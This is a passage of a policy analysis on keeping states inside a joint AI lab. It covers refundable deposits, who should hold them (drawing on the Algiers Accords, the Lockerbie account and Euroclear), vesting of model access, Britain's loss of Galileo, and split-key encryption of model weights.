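A proportional refund would be fairer than full forfeiture and would deter just as well. A member that contributes 8 instead of 10 saves 1.2 after counting its lost benefit, but it loses a fifth of its deposit, which is 1.4 if the deposit is 7. The lab could use proportional refunds for late or missing contributions and reserve full forfeiture for rival programs.

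Deposits can stop members from cheating, but they don't stop states from competing to stay out of a scheme that can go ahead without them. Suppose the scheme needs only three of the five states. If three join, each member gains 2, while each of the two outsiders gains 12 because it benefits without paying. A fourth state would gain only 6 by joining, so it prefers to stay out.

A lab is less vulnerable to free-riding than a climate treaty because it can deny outsiders its products. If outsiders received only a quarter of the benefits, the fourth state would gain 3 by staying out and 6 by joining, so it would prefer to join. But a lab that published its models, as EFAI might, would face the same problem as a climate treaty.

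If one state's refusal to join cancels the agreement and every deposit is returned, no state can gain by staying out, because there is no agreement to benefit from. Gersbach, Hummel and Winkler (2021), in *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, doubt that states would follow this rule, since the remaining states would do better by going ahead without the one that refused. They point out that almost all the other parties to the Paris climate agreement stood by it after the United States announced its withdrawal. In a lab, a threat to abandon the project would be credible only if the others couldn't do without the state that refused.

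Gersbach and colleagues propose a fund that doesn't depend on every state. Each member pays an initial fee. The fund invests the money and pays out part of it each year, in proportion to how far each country has cut its emissions. A country that leaves loses its claim on all future payments. In their simulation of twelve world regions, a fund worth less than 0.5% of world GDP would sustain a modest agreement that included every region.

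A lab could copy the yearly refunds, but each member's deposit would then shrink while its temptation to leave may be growing. If a member deposits 100 and gets back 20 a year, only 40 is left after three years. If its temptation to leave has doubled every year, it is eight times as large by then. *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime* (2012) has a better schedule. Each country pays a deposit at ratification, adds to it every year until its commitments begin, and recovers everything at the end of the period if it has met its target. The deposit should be at least as large as the cost of complying. In the five-member example that would be 10 instead of 6, which leaves a margin in case a member benefits less from its own contribution than the others think.

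Hovi and his colleagues recommended this scheme, with interest on the refunds, but Hovi told Amundsen and colleagues that states were very unlikely to adopt it. Climate negotiators decide by consensus, so any country that expects to be punished can block strict enforcement. The founders of a lab can choose whom to invite, which reduces this obstacle but doesn't remove it.

### Experiments with deposits

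In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, Cherry and McEvoy (2013) tested a version of the two-stage scheme in the laboratory. Participants decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit. If enough joined, the members chose their contributions, and those who kept their commitments got their deposits back. If too few joined, the deposits were refunded immediately and everyone played an ordinary voluntary contributions game.

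Groups earned close to the most they could from cooperation when the agreement required everyone to join. The deposits were far less effective, and in some cases disrupted cooperation, when only some members had to join. This fits the example, in which each state would rather be outside a partial agreement.

An earlier experiment by McEvoy (2008) supports the same conclusion. Members of a coalition could break their commitments and had to pay for enforcement themselves, which reduced total contributions and left a significant amount of cheating. Average contributions rose significantly when the coalition could form only if everybody joined. The two experiments share an author, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

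Cherry and McEvoy (2017), in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, found that even deposits too small to make cheating unprofitable could help. The scheme also remained highly effective when participants were uncertain how much they would benefit from cooperating. A deposit of 3 in the five-member example would still leave a cheat 3 better off, so the payoffs alone can't explain why small deposits work. Cherry and McEvoy suggest that paying a deposit helps participants coordinate. The survey on hostages offers two further explanations: people see a pledge as a kindness to be returned, and they like to act consistently with their earlier choices.

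These motives are probably weaker between governments. The minister who paid the deposit may have left office by the time the government considers leaving, and the successor may feel no need to be consistent with the earlier decision. A drafter shouldn't rely on a small deposit to keep a member from leaving when it has much to gain, but a small deposit could be useful at the start, when members mainly need reassurance that the others are serious.

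Participants in laboratory experiments are usually students playing for small sums. Their behaviour is good evidence about whether people can understand a deposit scheme and use it to coordinate. This matters for states too, because a scheme that confused students in an experiment would be unlikely to survive a treaty negotiation. But the experiments are poor evidence about how a cabinet would act if it thought national security was at stake. The experimenter also sees every contribution and reliably returns the money, whereas states would have to worry about secret breaches and wrongful seizure. Deposits therefore probably work better in experiments than they would between states.

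### What to deposit

The asset has to keep its value, and the member must be unable to recover or cancel it alone.

| Asset | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Its value is clear and the lab can return it quickly | Anyone who seizes it can spend it |
| Government bonds | They earn interest | A member could refuse to pay its own bonds |
| Gold | No other government has to honour it | It earns nothing and its price moves |
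| AI chips | Losing them slows a rival program | They age quickly and are useful to whoever seizes them |
| Shares in the lab | They gain value as the lab succeeds | A member that expects to beat the lab expects them to fall |

A member that deposits bonds should therefore use those of other governments, preferably several, so that no single issuer can cancel the whole deposit.

Unlike the other deposits, chips are useful to the lab while it holds them. According to the survey on hostages, a pledge is easier to sustain if it also makes the relationship more productive, as when a worker who moves near the job spends less time commuting. Chips in a lab data centre outside the member's territory would train the lab's models while serving as a deposit. But if their value halves every two years, a deposit of 80 is worth 20 after four years. The member would have to replace old chips regularly,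 and the treaty should set the deposit in terms of current performance rather than a number of chips.

A deposit that mixes chips with bonds or cash seems best for most labs. Losing the chips would reduce what a member could do in its first months alone, while the bonds or cash would keep their value until the project ends.

### How large a deposit should be and what it costs

A deposit can be somewhat smaller than a penalty that the lab has to collect. In the earlier example of a secret rival program, the penalty had to be 50, partly because the other members had only an 80% chance of acting once they found the program. If holding the deposit raises that chance to 95%, a deposit of about 42 is enough. For an open withdrawal, the figure falls from 37.5 to about 32. The reduction is limited because a deposit doesn't help inspectors find a secret program.

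Like other exit penalties, the deposit should vary by member. Gerber and Wichardt allow it to depend on each member's costs, benefits and contribution.

A member that deposits €50 billion loses €1 billion a year if the deposit's return is two percentage points below what the member could earn elsewhere or what it pays to borrow the money. That is close to EFAI's headline budget for its whole first phase. A deposit on that scale makes sense only for a much larger lab whose members could gain tens of billions by leaving.

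Even then, the cost could grow quickly. If the temptation to leave doubled every year and the deposit kept pace, the €50 billion deposit would reach €400 billion after three years and cost €8 billion a year. Few governments could afford this. Deposits can offset a temptation that is small or grows slowly, but a lab that expects rapid progress would also need penalties that grow as its models improve, such as the loss of hosted access.

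### Who receives a lost deposit

Paying lost deposits to the other members makes joining easier, and the survey on hostages reports that such compensation strongly affected trust and cooperation in experiments. But the payments also give members a reason to find a breach where there isn't one, even if an independent custodian holds the money.

Suppose each of five members has deposited 50, and a lost deposit goes to the other four in equal shares of 12.5. If a member's future participation is worth 8 to each of the others, they each gain 4.5 by expelling it on a false charge. If half of the deposit goes elsewhere, they each receive 6.25 and are better off keeping the member.

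The danger increases as the project nears its end, when members have less left to contribute. If the accused member's future participation is worth only 3 to each of the others, they can safely receive no more than 12 of the 50 in total. Unequal power also increases the danger. Under Forethought's plan, if lost deposits were divided in proportion to equity, the United States would collect most of any other member's deposit and might also have enough votes to declare the breach by itself.

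Sending all lost deposits outside the lab, perhaps to a global health fund, would remove this motive. But members would then receive nothing for the harm they suffered from a real defection, and they would have less reason to pursue one. A compromise would be to pay members up to their proven losses and send the rest to a recipient that is named in the treaty and that no member controls.

Members' deposits could also guarantee that they judge one another fairly. The survey suggests pledges on both sides when both can cheat, and in a lab the majority can cheat by falsely finding a member in breach and seizing its deposit. The treaty could let the accused member appeal to a tribunal and make those that voted for a false finding repay double what they received. If the tribunal corrects 60% of false findings, a member that gains 12.5 from a false finding would repay 15 on average, so voting for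 it would be a net loss. If the tribunal wrongly overturns 10% of correct findings, the average repayment would be 2.5, so members would still have a reason to punish a real breach.

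## Who holds the deposit

A deposit doesn't deter a member that expects to get it back by putting pressure on the custodian. In the earlier example of an open withdrawal, a deposit of about 32 offset a temptation of 30 because the leaver had a 95% chance of losing it. If the custodian gives in to one leaver in four, that chance falls to 71%, and the deposit must rise to about 42. If the custodian also mistakenly pays out 5% of loyal members' deposits, it must rise to about 45.

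A custodian therefore has to be able to refuse demands from the other members as well as the depositor. It needs a release test that it can apply without settling the dispute, since a bank can check whether a certificate has arrived but not whether a training run broke a treaty. The arrangement also has to keep working if relations break down, because that is when both sides are most likely to claim the money.

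### The Algiers Accords

In January 1981 Iran was holding 52 Americans hostage, and the United States had frozen billions of dollars of Iranian assets. Neither government trusted the other to keep a promise once it had what it wanted. Algeria had carried messages between them. It published the terms as its own declarations, and each government accepted them separately. Under the text in Trans-Lex's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), the exchange had three steps:

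1. The United States moved Iranian cash, gold and securities worth $7.955 billion into an escrow account, in which a third party holds assets until an agreed condition is met. The Bank of England held the account in the name of Algeria's central bank.
2. Once Algeria's central bank announced that the assets had arrived, Iran had to let the hostages leave.
3. The Algerian government certified that all 52 had safely left Iran, and its central bank ordered the payments.

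Until Algeria issued the certificate, either government could cancel on 72 hours' notice. If the United States gave notice and the certificate still came within the 72 hours, the payments went ahead. If it didn't come, or if Iran cancelled, the assets went back to the United States.

The hostages flew out on 20 January. Of the $7.955 billion, $3.667 billion repaid loans from groups of banks, and $1.418 billion stayed in escrow to cover other bank debts and disputed sums. That left about $2.87 billion for Iran.

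The release test worked because it depended on a single event that Algeria could easily confirm, and because Algeria had no claim to the money. A lab could use the same sequence when a withdrawing member has to send back the lab's machines. An outside state would certify that the machines had crossed the border, and the custodian would then return the refundable part of the deposit.

### The account that Iran had to keep full

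The accords also created a longer-lasting deposit, which is closer to what a lab needs. The United States agreed to end its citizens' and companies' lawsuits against Iran and send their claims to a new tribunal in The Hague. A security account guaranteed that Iran would pay any awards against it.

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) describes how the security account worked. In August 1981 the United States transferred $2.038 billion of Iranian deposits to N.V. Settlement Bank, which the Dutch central bank managed. The bank put $1 billion into the account and sent the rest to Iran. If the balance fell below $500 million, the bank had to notify Iran, and Iran had to top up the account promptly. This duty would last until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had paid every award. Iran would then get back whatever remained.

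Iran topped up the account for many years. On 5 November 1992, after some large awards, the balance fell to about $254 million, and Iran stopped topping it up. The bank reported the shortfall by telex the same day, but it had no power to make Iran pay. The United States filed a claim in 1993, and the tribunal decided it in December 2000.

Iran argued that the account already held enough, because the pending private claims totaled at most $62 million before interest. The tribunal answered that the two governments could have agreed on a guarantee that shrank as claims were settled, but had chosen a fixed minimum. It found Iran in breach but issued no order, because it expected Iran to comply.

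Iran still didn't pay. In the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the judges formally asked it to pay and acknowledged that they could not enforce their decisions. They also refused to suspend Iran's own claims while it still owed the money. In the earlier case, the United States had asked to pay any awards it owed Iran into the account until the balance recovered, and the tribunal had refused that too.

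The claimants still got their money. The U.S. Department of State's *Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal* counts about 4,700 private claims and more than $2.5 billion in awards to Americans. If all of that passed through the account, as Iran told the tribunal, at least $1.5 billion came from interest and later deposits.

The account fell below its floor only after it had paid most of the awards it was set up to secure. A late failure could do more harm to a lab, because its deposits may have to grow every year to keep up with the temptation to leave. The lab would then depend on top-ups most heavily near the end, and a member planning to leave would have a strong reason to stop paying. The treaty should therefore let the lab divert anything it owes a member that stops paying into the deposit, and suspend that member's hosted access until the balance recovers. Iran agreed to a similar diversion in 1996,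 when part of a settlement it was due went into the account. The tribunal never decided whether it could have ordered one without Iran's consent.

### Four later arrangements

| Arrangement | Release test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UN Compensation Commission, from 1991 | A UN body approves a claim for losses from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait | Claimants received about $52 billion by 2022 |
| Lockerbie account, from 2003 | The UN and the United States lift sanctions on Libya, and the United States takes it off a terrorism list | Families received $8 million of the promised $10 million per victim, and Libya took back the rest |
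| Iranian funds in Qatar, from 2023 | Iran buys food, medicine or other approved goods | The United States and Qatar blocked payments within a month |
| Russian reserves at Euroclear, from 2022 | No agreed test, so EU governments decide | The reserves were still frozen in November 2026 |

The UN fund avoided the top-up problem by taking its share of Iraq's oil revenue before Iraq received it. Iraq refused to sell oil on the UN's terms until 1996, which left the fund almost empty for five years. Once sales began, buyers paid into a UN account, and the UN took 30% for the fund. The Security Council later cut the share to 25% and then to 5%. A lab that pays profits to its members could hold back part of each payment in the same way, but it would have nothing to hold back until it made a profit.

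Libya deposited $2.7 billion at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Swiss-based bank owned by central banks, for the families of the 270 people killed in the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. The families would receive $4 million per victim when the UN lifted its sanctions, another $4 million when the United States lifted its own, and $2 million when the United States stopped listing Libya as a state sponsor of terrorism. Both sets of sanctions had been lifted by September 2004, but Libya was still on the list when the deadline passed, so it took back about $540 million in 2005. The United States removed Libya from the list in 2006, but the families received the last $2 million per victim only after a new agreement in 2008.

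The custodian behaved well, letting Libya recover the money even though the claimants badly wanted it. The weak point was a condition that depended on a decision the American government made for its own reasons, so a lab's release test shouldn't depend on an export licence or a vote in a member's parliament.

The Qatar funds were about $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue that had been stuck in South Korea because of American sanctions. The money moved to Qatari banks in September 2023 as part of a prisoner exchange. Iran released five Americans, but it could spend the money only on approved purchases. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, and within days American officials told members of Congress that they had agreed with Qatar to block any payment. Iran had released the prisoners first and then depended on continuing American approval to use the money, whereas in 1981 the assets were transferred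 as soon as the hostages were free.

Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for investors around the world, never agreed to act as an intermediary between Russia and the European Union. The EU froze Russia's reserves after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, at first through sanctions that governments had to renew unanimously every six months, so any one government could have released the money by refusing to renew them. The EU made the freeze indefinite in December 2025, the same month its leaders failed to agree on a plan to use the assets for Ukraine. Belgium's prime minister led the opposition to the plan.

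The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026) shows what this costs a custodian. Euroclear reported in October that it held €204 billion in Russian assets and that sanctions and Russian countermeasures had directly cost it €233 million in 2026, including €162 million set aside for claims in Russian courts. It could easily cover these costs because the assets had earned €3.6 billion so far that year. Most such earnings go to the EU to support Ukraine, and those payments have reached €8 billion since July 2024.

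The litigation has also spread. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay Russia's central bank €200 billion in damages. The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026) reports that Euroclear tried to block the ruling. On 23 July the EU gave its courts the power to order claimants to drop such Russian proceedings, or to stop seeking enforcement anywhere in the world. The central bank challenged the new rule in September, arguing that the EU had changed the law to interfere in the case, according to *ЦБ обвинил Евросоюз в изменении законов ради вмешательства в спор с Euroclear* in the Russian magazine Эксперт. A Moscow appeal court has upheld the damages.

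### Money pledged and money frozen

Libya came closest to a voluntary pledge, though it was paying to escape sanctions. Iran left $1 billion in the security account as a condition of recovering other frozen assets, and Iraq had just lost a war. None of them is a precedent for friendly governments handing over money they could have spent freely. The cases are better evidence of how custodians behave under strain than of whether states will volunteer deposits.

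A deposit is more reliable than freezing a leaver's reserves after it defects, because the member knows about the deposit and can't withdraw it. Russia had roughly $300 billion within reach of Western governments when it invaded Ukraine, and its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said afterwards that nobody could have predicted the freeze. A government can't be deterred by a freeze it doesn't expect, and it can move its money first if it does expect one.

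Consent also narrows what the two sides can later dispute. Iran spent years disputing how much it had to keep in the account, but accepted that the account existed to pay awards against it. Russia, which did not consent to the freeze, disputes its whole basis.

Asset freezes may even make deposits harder to obtain. In The Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament*, a Euroclear director reports that market players have questioned Europe's commitment to the rule of law and the protection of assets. A government deciding whether to leave billions in a European bank would have the same concern. The host could reassure it with a law that exempts the deposit from unrelated sanctions.

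### Choosing a custodian and its legal protection

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is a natural candidate to hold cash, bonds or gold. It has held a politically sensitive account before, and treaties and Swiss law protect its deposits from seizure. But its owners are central banks, including those of several likely members of any joint lab, and it could decline the job.

Legal protection should cover both the deposit and the bank that holds it, as it did for the Algiers custodian. The exchange of notes between the United States and the Netherlands (Overheid.nl, *Notawisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Regering*, 1981) barred creditors in either country from seizing the security account or money the bank had placed elsewhere. The Dutch bank had immunity from lawsuits over its duties, except where the parties agreed otherwise, and it could not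 invest the money in the United States or Iran.

Other Iranian money had no such protection. The Algemeiner's *US Rejects Iran’s Legal Claim to Recover $1.75 Billion in Frozen Assets* describes a 2016 US Supreme Court ruling that $1.75 billion belonging to Iran's central bank should go to relatives of people killed in the 1983 Beirut barracks bombing, among others. Those families had no part in the 1981 agreement. A deposit in a lab would need protection from outside claimants like these, as well as from the other members, in every country where the custodian keeps or invests the money.

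The parties still have to be able to sue one another. In the Algiers arrangement, the parties gave up their immunity for disputes about the account, but only before the tribunal and certain courts. Anyone suing the Dutch bank under the agreement had to do so in Amsterdam. The lab's treaty could copy this and choose the law of the custodian's home state, so that the bank doesn't face contradictory orders from several countries. Euroclear's troubles also suggest that the members should promise to cover the custodian's legal costs, and that the custodian should keep none of its own assets where the depositor's courts can reach them.

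Smaller omissions can cause disputes too. The Algiers declarations did not specify who would get the interest on the security account. The tribunal had to decide in 1982, and kept the interest in a separate account that Iran could use to top up the security account.

### Who certifies a breach

If a member withdraws openly, the treaty could instruct the custodian to act on a copy of the member's notice. For defection, a technical panel should decide whether the member has defected and, if so, send the custodian a short certificate stating how much to pay and to whom. The custodian would check the signatures and pay once any time allowed for appeal has passed.

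A member that expects to lose will try to stop the panel from meeting. The Iran-United States tribunal has nine members. Each government appoints three, and those six choose the other three. If they can't agree, an outside authority chooses. This made it hard for either government to stop the tribunal's work by refusing to cooperate. The tribunal kept working even during American attacks on Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988. A lab could adopt this rule and draw none of the decisive members from the accused state or its accusers.

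The treaty also needs a default for when no certificate arrives. If the deposit then goes back to the member, the member gains by delaying the panel, and if it goes to the others, they do. Keeping it in the account with interest rewards delay less, although a loyal member could wait years for its money. A deadline after which an outside authority appoints a new panel would limit that wait.

### One custodian or several

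Suppose each possible custodian would wrongly return the deposit to one leaver in four. Splitting the money equally among three custodians doesn't change the leaver's expected loss, but it makes the loss more predictable. If the custodians' failures are unrelated, the leaver's chance of getting everything back falls from 25% to under 2%.

Joint control works better. If all the money stays in one account and two of three custodians must approve any payment, the chance of a wrongful return falls from 25% to about 16%. In the opening example, the deposit needed for an open withdrawal falls from 42 to about 37. Requiring all three to approve would cut wrongful returns further, but a single hostile government could then block the return of an honest member's money.

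These figures hold only if the custodians aren't all vulnerable to the same pressure. If the United States were the member leaving, three banks that depend on access to dollars might all give in to it. American objections stopped payments from the Qatar funds even though the money was held outside the United States. Perhaps no custodian could withhold a large deposit from the United States against its will, which is a serious limit on deposits in a plan like Forethought's.

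### When the host is a member

A state that hosts the custodian could seize the deposits on the day it leaves. Forethought's founding members would include both countries that held money under the Algiers Accords, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, so the founders would do better to choose a custodian in a non-member country. This matters less in EFAI, where several founding states have large financial centres but all are bound by EU law. A deposit in Belgium or Luxembourg would be subject to the same courts.

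If no outsider will hold the deposits, each member's deposit should at least be kept in another member's territory. A host would then hold its partners' money but not its own, and would know that if it seized that money, a partner could seize its deposit in return. That protection disappears if one member hosts much more than it has deposited elsewhere, so the two amounts should roughly match for each member.

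The United States has itself held an opponent's money. Before the 1979 revolution, Iran had paid for American weapons through a trust fund in the United States. It recovered the $400 million balance only in 2016, along with about $1.3 billion in interest, according to a State Department statement quoted by The Jewish Press (2016). The repayment almost exactly coincided with Iran's release of five American prisoners (Mondaq). If an opponent holds a member's deposit, the member may have to offer something extra to get it back.

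### Chips and model weights

A custodian can hold chips, but unlike a bank holding bonds, it has to power and repair them. Its host could also requisition the chips for its own AI program, and returning them could require an American export licence, which would give the United States a veto over the release. The treaty could reduce these risks by having the custodian hold legal title to the chips while a bank holds cash against their value. If the chips didn't arrive within, say, 90 days of the release order, the member would receive the cash.

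Model weights make a poor deposit because a member that keeps its own copy loses nothing by forfeiting the one in custody. The custodian's staff could also copy the weights, and returning the deposit wouldn't undo the damage.

A custodian could still hold weights for a different purpose. Software customers sometimes have a supplier place its source code with a third party, which releases it if the supplier goes out of business. The members of a lab could likewise keep a copy of its latest model with a custodian outside the state that hosts most of the machines. If the host withdrew and cut off the others, they would receive that copy and could continue work on their own computers. The host's exit would then do less damage, and the host would gain less by leaving.

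The test for releasing weights would have to be stricter than the test for releasing money, because weights that several governments have copied can't be recovered the way a mistaken payment can. Encrypting the weights under keys shared among several holders would make theft harder, but it wouldn't help after a mistaken release.

### Signs of a weak arrangement

The clearest warning sign is a depositor that misses a top-up or pays late without explanation, which is how Iran's deposit fell below its required minimum while claims were still pending. A vacant seat on the panel that certifies breaches is also a serious sign, as is a release rule that depends on somebody renewing a decision every few months.

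The custodian's position can also change. It may open a business in the depositor's territory, or its host country may join the lab or pass a law that lets unrelated creditors reach the account. Euroclear's experience suggests that a replacement is hard to arrange once a dispute has begun. At the November hearing, Euroclear's director complained that none of the proposals set out how EU governments would absorb the risks to financial institutions. In September, a leading advocate of moving the reserves to a new European custodian could not explain how the EU would compensate Euroclear or Belgium. A lab should name a successor custodian and agree on the compensation at signing.

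It could also test the arrangement every year. The panel would certify compliance, the custodian would return 1% of each deposit, and members would then pay that money back in. A custodian that can't make this payment while members are on good terms is unlikely to manage one during a dispute.

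## Access to models and know-how that is earned over time

A deposit needs a custodian that can withstand pressure from governments. The lab doesn't need a custodian if a member that leaves loses something the lab still controls, such as hosted access to its newest models.

### What the lab can take back

Some benefits stay with a member for good once it has received them.

| Benefit | Can the lab take it back? | When to grant it |
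|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to current models | Yes, at once | From the first day |
| Access to future models | Yes, by not supplying them | Promise it at signing |
| Research contracts | Yes, when they end | From the first day, for work that isn't sensitive |
| Unpublished methods | No | In stages, as the member has more to lose |
| What staff have learned | No, although it goes out of date | In stages |
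| Copies of model weights | No | Last, or never |

Methods that the lab has published hardly affect the decision to leave, because outsiders have them too.

Suppose staying is worth 100 to a member, whether it has hosted access to the model or its own copy of the weights. Without a copy, leaving is worth 90, so the member stays. With a copy, leaving is worth 130, because the member could run the model at home and build on it. Handing over the copy therefore lets the member gain 30 by leaving, without making membership any more valuable.

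Even with hosted access, a member can save a model's answers and train its own system on them, so the lab should watch for unusually heavy use. Some states would join mainly to learn how frontier training works, so holding back methods makes membership less attractive to them.

### Britain's loss of Galileo

When Britain left the European Union, it lost access to the Public Regulated Service, an encrypted signal it had helped to build as part of the Galileo satellite navigation system. The service is for defence and other government uses, while Galileo's open signal is available to everyone. EU Reporter's *Brexit satellite disruption to cost UK 1 billion per day* (2020) puts Britain's lost investment at £1.2 billion.

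The EU said it would deny Britain access to Galileo's encrypted signal, citing legal limits on sharing sensitive security information with a non-member. According to *UK says shut out of EU's Galileo sat-nav* (2018), newspapers expected Britain to demand about £1 billion in compensation. SpaceNews reported that Theresa May abandoned the talks on 30 November 2018 and announced that Britain would explore building its own system.

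Britain had some of the know-how to build its own satellite navigation system, because it had developed a large part of Galileo's technology, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Brexit Effects Extend to Medium-Earth Orbit*. It would keep that experience even if the EU switched off the signal. Money was the larger obstacle. The government set aside £92 million for early work, while SatNews' *UK to Launch £5Billion Galileo Replacement as MoD Identifies EU ‘Security Flaw’* (2020) put the full price at about four times what Britain had invested in Galileo. The New World's *UK to begin process of purchasing sat-nav system* reported that Boris Johnson had agreed to spend about £500 million on a 20% stake in OneWeb, a satellite operator, as an alternative. The government closed its own navigation programme in September 2020.

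After losing access to Galileo's encrypted signal, Britain decided not to spend £5 billion on its own satellite navigation system, which suggests that it valued the signal at less than that. It could still use the American GPS, although RUSI's *Brexit in Space* warns that the operator of such a system can degrade or deny the signal. Losing hosted access to a lab's models would likewise be a weak penalty if a departing member could buy something similar from a private company.

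The headline cost of £1 billion a day greatly overstates what Britain lost by leaving Galileo. According to *U.K. Says Disruption to Satellite Navigation Would Cost Billions*, this was the government's estimate for a sustained disruption to satellite navigation. Britain kept access to Galileo's open signal, and in its guidance, *UK involvement in the EU Space Programme*, the government expects most users to notice no difference. However, British-based firms can't bid for new Galileo contracts.

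Contracts also mattered in Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, which Britain rejoined in January 2024. Much of its data had been free to British users all along, but rejoining let British firms bid for more of the work. EFAI could penalise exit in the same way, by reserving research contracts for members even if it publishes its models.

Galileo is evidence that an organisation will cut off a close ally when its rules require it to. Like the exit bill, it is poor evidence on whether penalties deter members from leaving, because Britain had already voted to leave.

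### Vesting schedules

Suppose each member receives a right worth 100 to use the lab's models, and a fifth of that right vests every year. A member that leaves keeps the vested part and loses the rest. After one year it has 80 left to lose, then 60, 40, 20 and finally nothing. The temptation to leave may grow over the same period. The table uses the earlier schedule, in which the temptation starts at 30 and doubles every year. It excludes the entitlement from the temptation to avoid counting it twice.

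| End of year | Temptation to leave | Unvested: one grant of 100 | Unvested: a new grant of 100 every year | Unvested: yearly grants that double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 120 | 60 | 140 | 220 |
| 3 | 240 | 40 | 180 | 480 |
| 4 | 480 | 20 | 200 | 980 |
| 5 | 960 | 0 | 200 | 1,960 |

A single grant stops deterring exit during the second year. If the lab makes a new five-year grant of 100 at the start of every year, the unvested total eventually reaches 200 just before each new grant (80, 60, 40 and 20 from the last four) and 300 just after it. A member planning to leave would therefore go just before a new grant. Smaller monthly grants would remove most of that dip.

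Grants of constant value still become too small to keep a member from leaving if the gain from leaving keeps doubling. Grants that also double would remain large enough, but the fifth would have to be worth 1,600. The lab may be able to increase their value without promising more hours of access each time, because an hour on next year's model should be worth more than an hour on this year's. A member that expects to build something better itself will put a low value on that promise, as it would on shares in the lab.

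Vesting weakens deterrence, but it reassures governments that worry about having to leave, since a state forced out by a change of government after three years keeps 60 of the 100. A member should keep its vested rights only if it withdraws openly. In the earlier example, a secret rival program has a 60% chance of being punished, so at the end of the first year the expected loss from forfeiting the unvested 80 is only 48, less than the temptation of 60. Cancelling the vested 20 as well raises the expected loss to 60, if the member hasn't used any of it yet. It also means the lab doesn't have to supply a competitor.

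In *Severance Pay, Pensions, and Efficient Mobility*, Lazear (1982) points out that vesting offers little protection if one side can change the benefit formula. An employer can comply with a vesting law and still design a pension that is worth very little until the last years before retirement. A majority of a lab's members could similarly reduce the value of vested access by charging former members a high price for it. The treaty should therefore fix the price, the amount of computing time, and the models covered.

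### The theory of delayed reward

In Lazear's larger theory, pay rises with age because firms pay young workers less than they produce and older workers more. Workers caught shirking lose the higher pay still to come, which gives all workers a reason to work hard even when nobody is watching. Lazear examined 244 large American pension plans, covering about 8 million workers, and found that pensions were commonly worth more to workers who retired early. Employers would pay older workers to leave only if those workers cost more than they produced.

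A lab that delays rewards could also end up with long-standing members that receive more than they contribute but won't leave. Lazear proposes paying workers who leave early the amount the employer saves, and paying nothing to those dismissed for misconduct. A lab could similarly compensate members that withdraw but not those that defect.

Delayed pay is weakest at the start. Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, compare it to a trust fund that a worker forfeits if caught shirking. In the earlier example, the fund has to reach 50 to meet the staying condition, which takes two and a half years if it starts empty and grows by 20 a year. If the temptation doubles every year, the fund is never large enough.

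A deposit discourages a member from leaving from the first day, so a lab could require one at the start and return it as the member's unvested rewards build up. A large grant at signing would also discourage early exit, but the lab would have to pay for it.

Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, studies agreements in which one side must honour the current terms and the other can break them. In the most efficient ones, rewards shift over time towards the side that can break the terms, until it has the best deal the relationship can sustain. If the committed side has more bargaining power at the start, the other side waits longer for that deal.

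In one of Ray's examples, a lender deals with a borrower who can refuse to repay. At first the loans are small and the borrower hands over everything it earns from them. The loans then grow, because a borrower with better years ahead has more to lose by defaulting. A lab member can leave with know-how much as a borrower can keep a loan, so a lab could share more sensitive methods as a member's future rewards increase. However, a member's outside opportunities improve as it learns, while the borrower's stay the same in Ray's example, so the lab's rewards would have to rise faster.

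### Who bears the wait

Some members lose out by waiting for access. In *Why Was There Mandatory Retirement?*, Lang (1987) replies to Lazear that delayed pay has costs whenever workers discount the future more heavily than the firm does, the firm might keep the money, or the firm sometimes punishes honest workers by mistake.

Among states, the first of these drawbacks mainly affects poorer members. A government that borrows at 3% values a benefit of 100 in five years at about 86 today, but one that borrows at 10% values it at only 62. The lab would have to promise the second government 139 to match the value to the first. If it promises both 100, the poorer state is also less deterred from leaving, because it has less to lose in today's terms.

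Late joiners would object to paying in for years before receiving what the founders already have. Under Forethought's plan, countries in good standing get some benefits without joining, so many might not bother to join if the extra benefits of membership took five years to vest. The lab could give them credit for the years they had already spent in good standing. That credit should cover hosted access but not sensitive methods, because a newcomer doesn't yet have much to lose by leaving.

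### Whether the lab would honour the later stages

A lab may be tempted to remove a member that has waited years for its reward, because it owes that member a lot. Ray concedes that rewards can't rise over time if the stronger side can freely replace its partner. They can if other partners would see the broken promise and react, or if finding a replacement is difficult. Under Forethought's plan, the Netherlands is better protected than New Zealand because its key role in the chip supply chain makes it harder to replace.

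Adding members can increase a dominant state's incentive to break its promises. Arvan and Esfahani (1993), in *Why Explicit Performance Bonds Are Absent from Employment Contracts*, show that a firm holding its workers' bonds gains more by cheating as it hires more people, while its gain from honesty has a limit. If a dominant state had eight partners, each with unvested access worth 200 units, it could escape 1,600 units of promises by taking over the lab. The reward for doing so would be highest when the lab was close to AGI and needed its partners least.

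An outside enforcer can make delayed rewards more believable. Many American states banned age discrimination before the federal government did, and *Age Discrimination Laws and Labor Market Efficiency* (Neumark and Stock, 1999) uses this difference in timing to study how the laws affected pay. Pay rose more steeply with age for people who started work under these laws. Neumark and Stock attribute this to workers being more willing to wait for higher pay once firms could no longer easily dismiss them when it came due. The evidence is indirect, because steeper pay could have other causes, such as more training. EFAI's members would have EU courts to enforce promises of delayed rewards, but a lab led by the United States would have no comparable court above it.

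### Split keys and kill switches

Forethought's plan includes technology meant to restrain the host. The lab would encrypt the model weights and give each founding member part of the key. At least two thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them. With nine founders, that means six, so any four could block decryption. The United States would count as only one founder for this purpose, despite its majority of the votes. Leaders of all the founding members would also have access to kill switches in the data centres.

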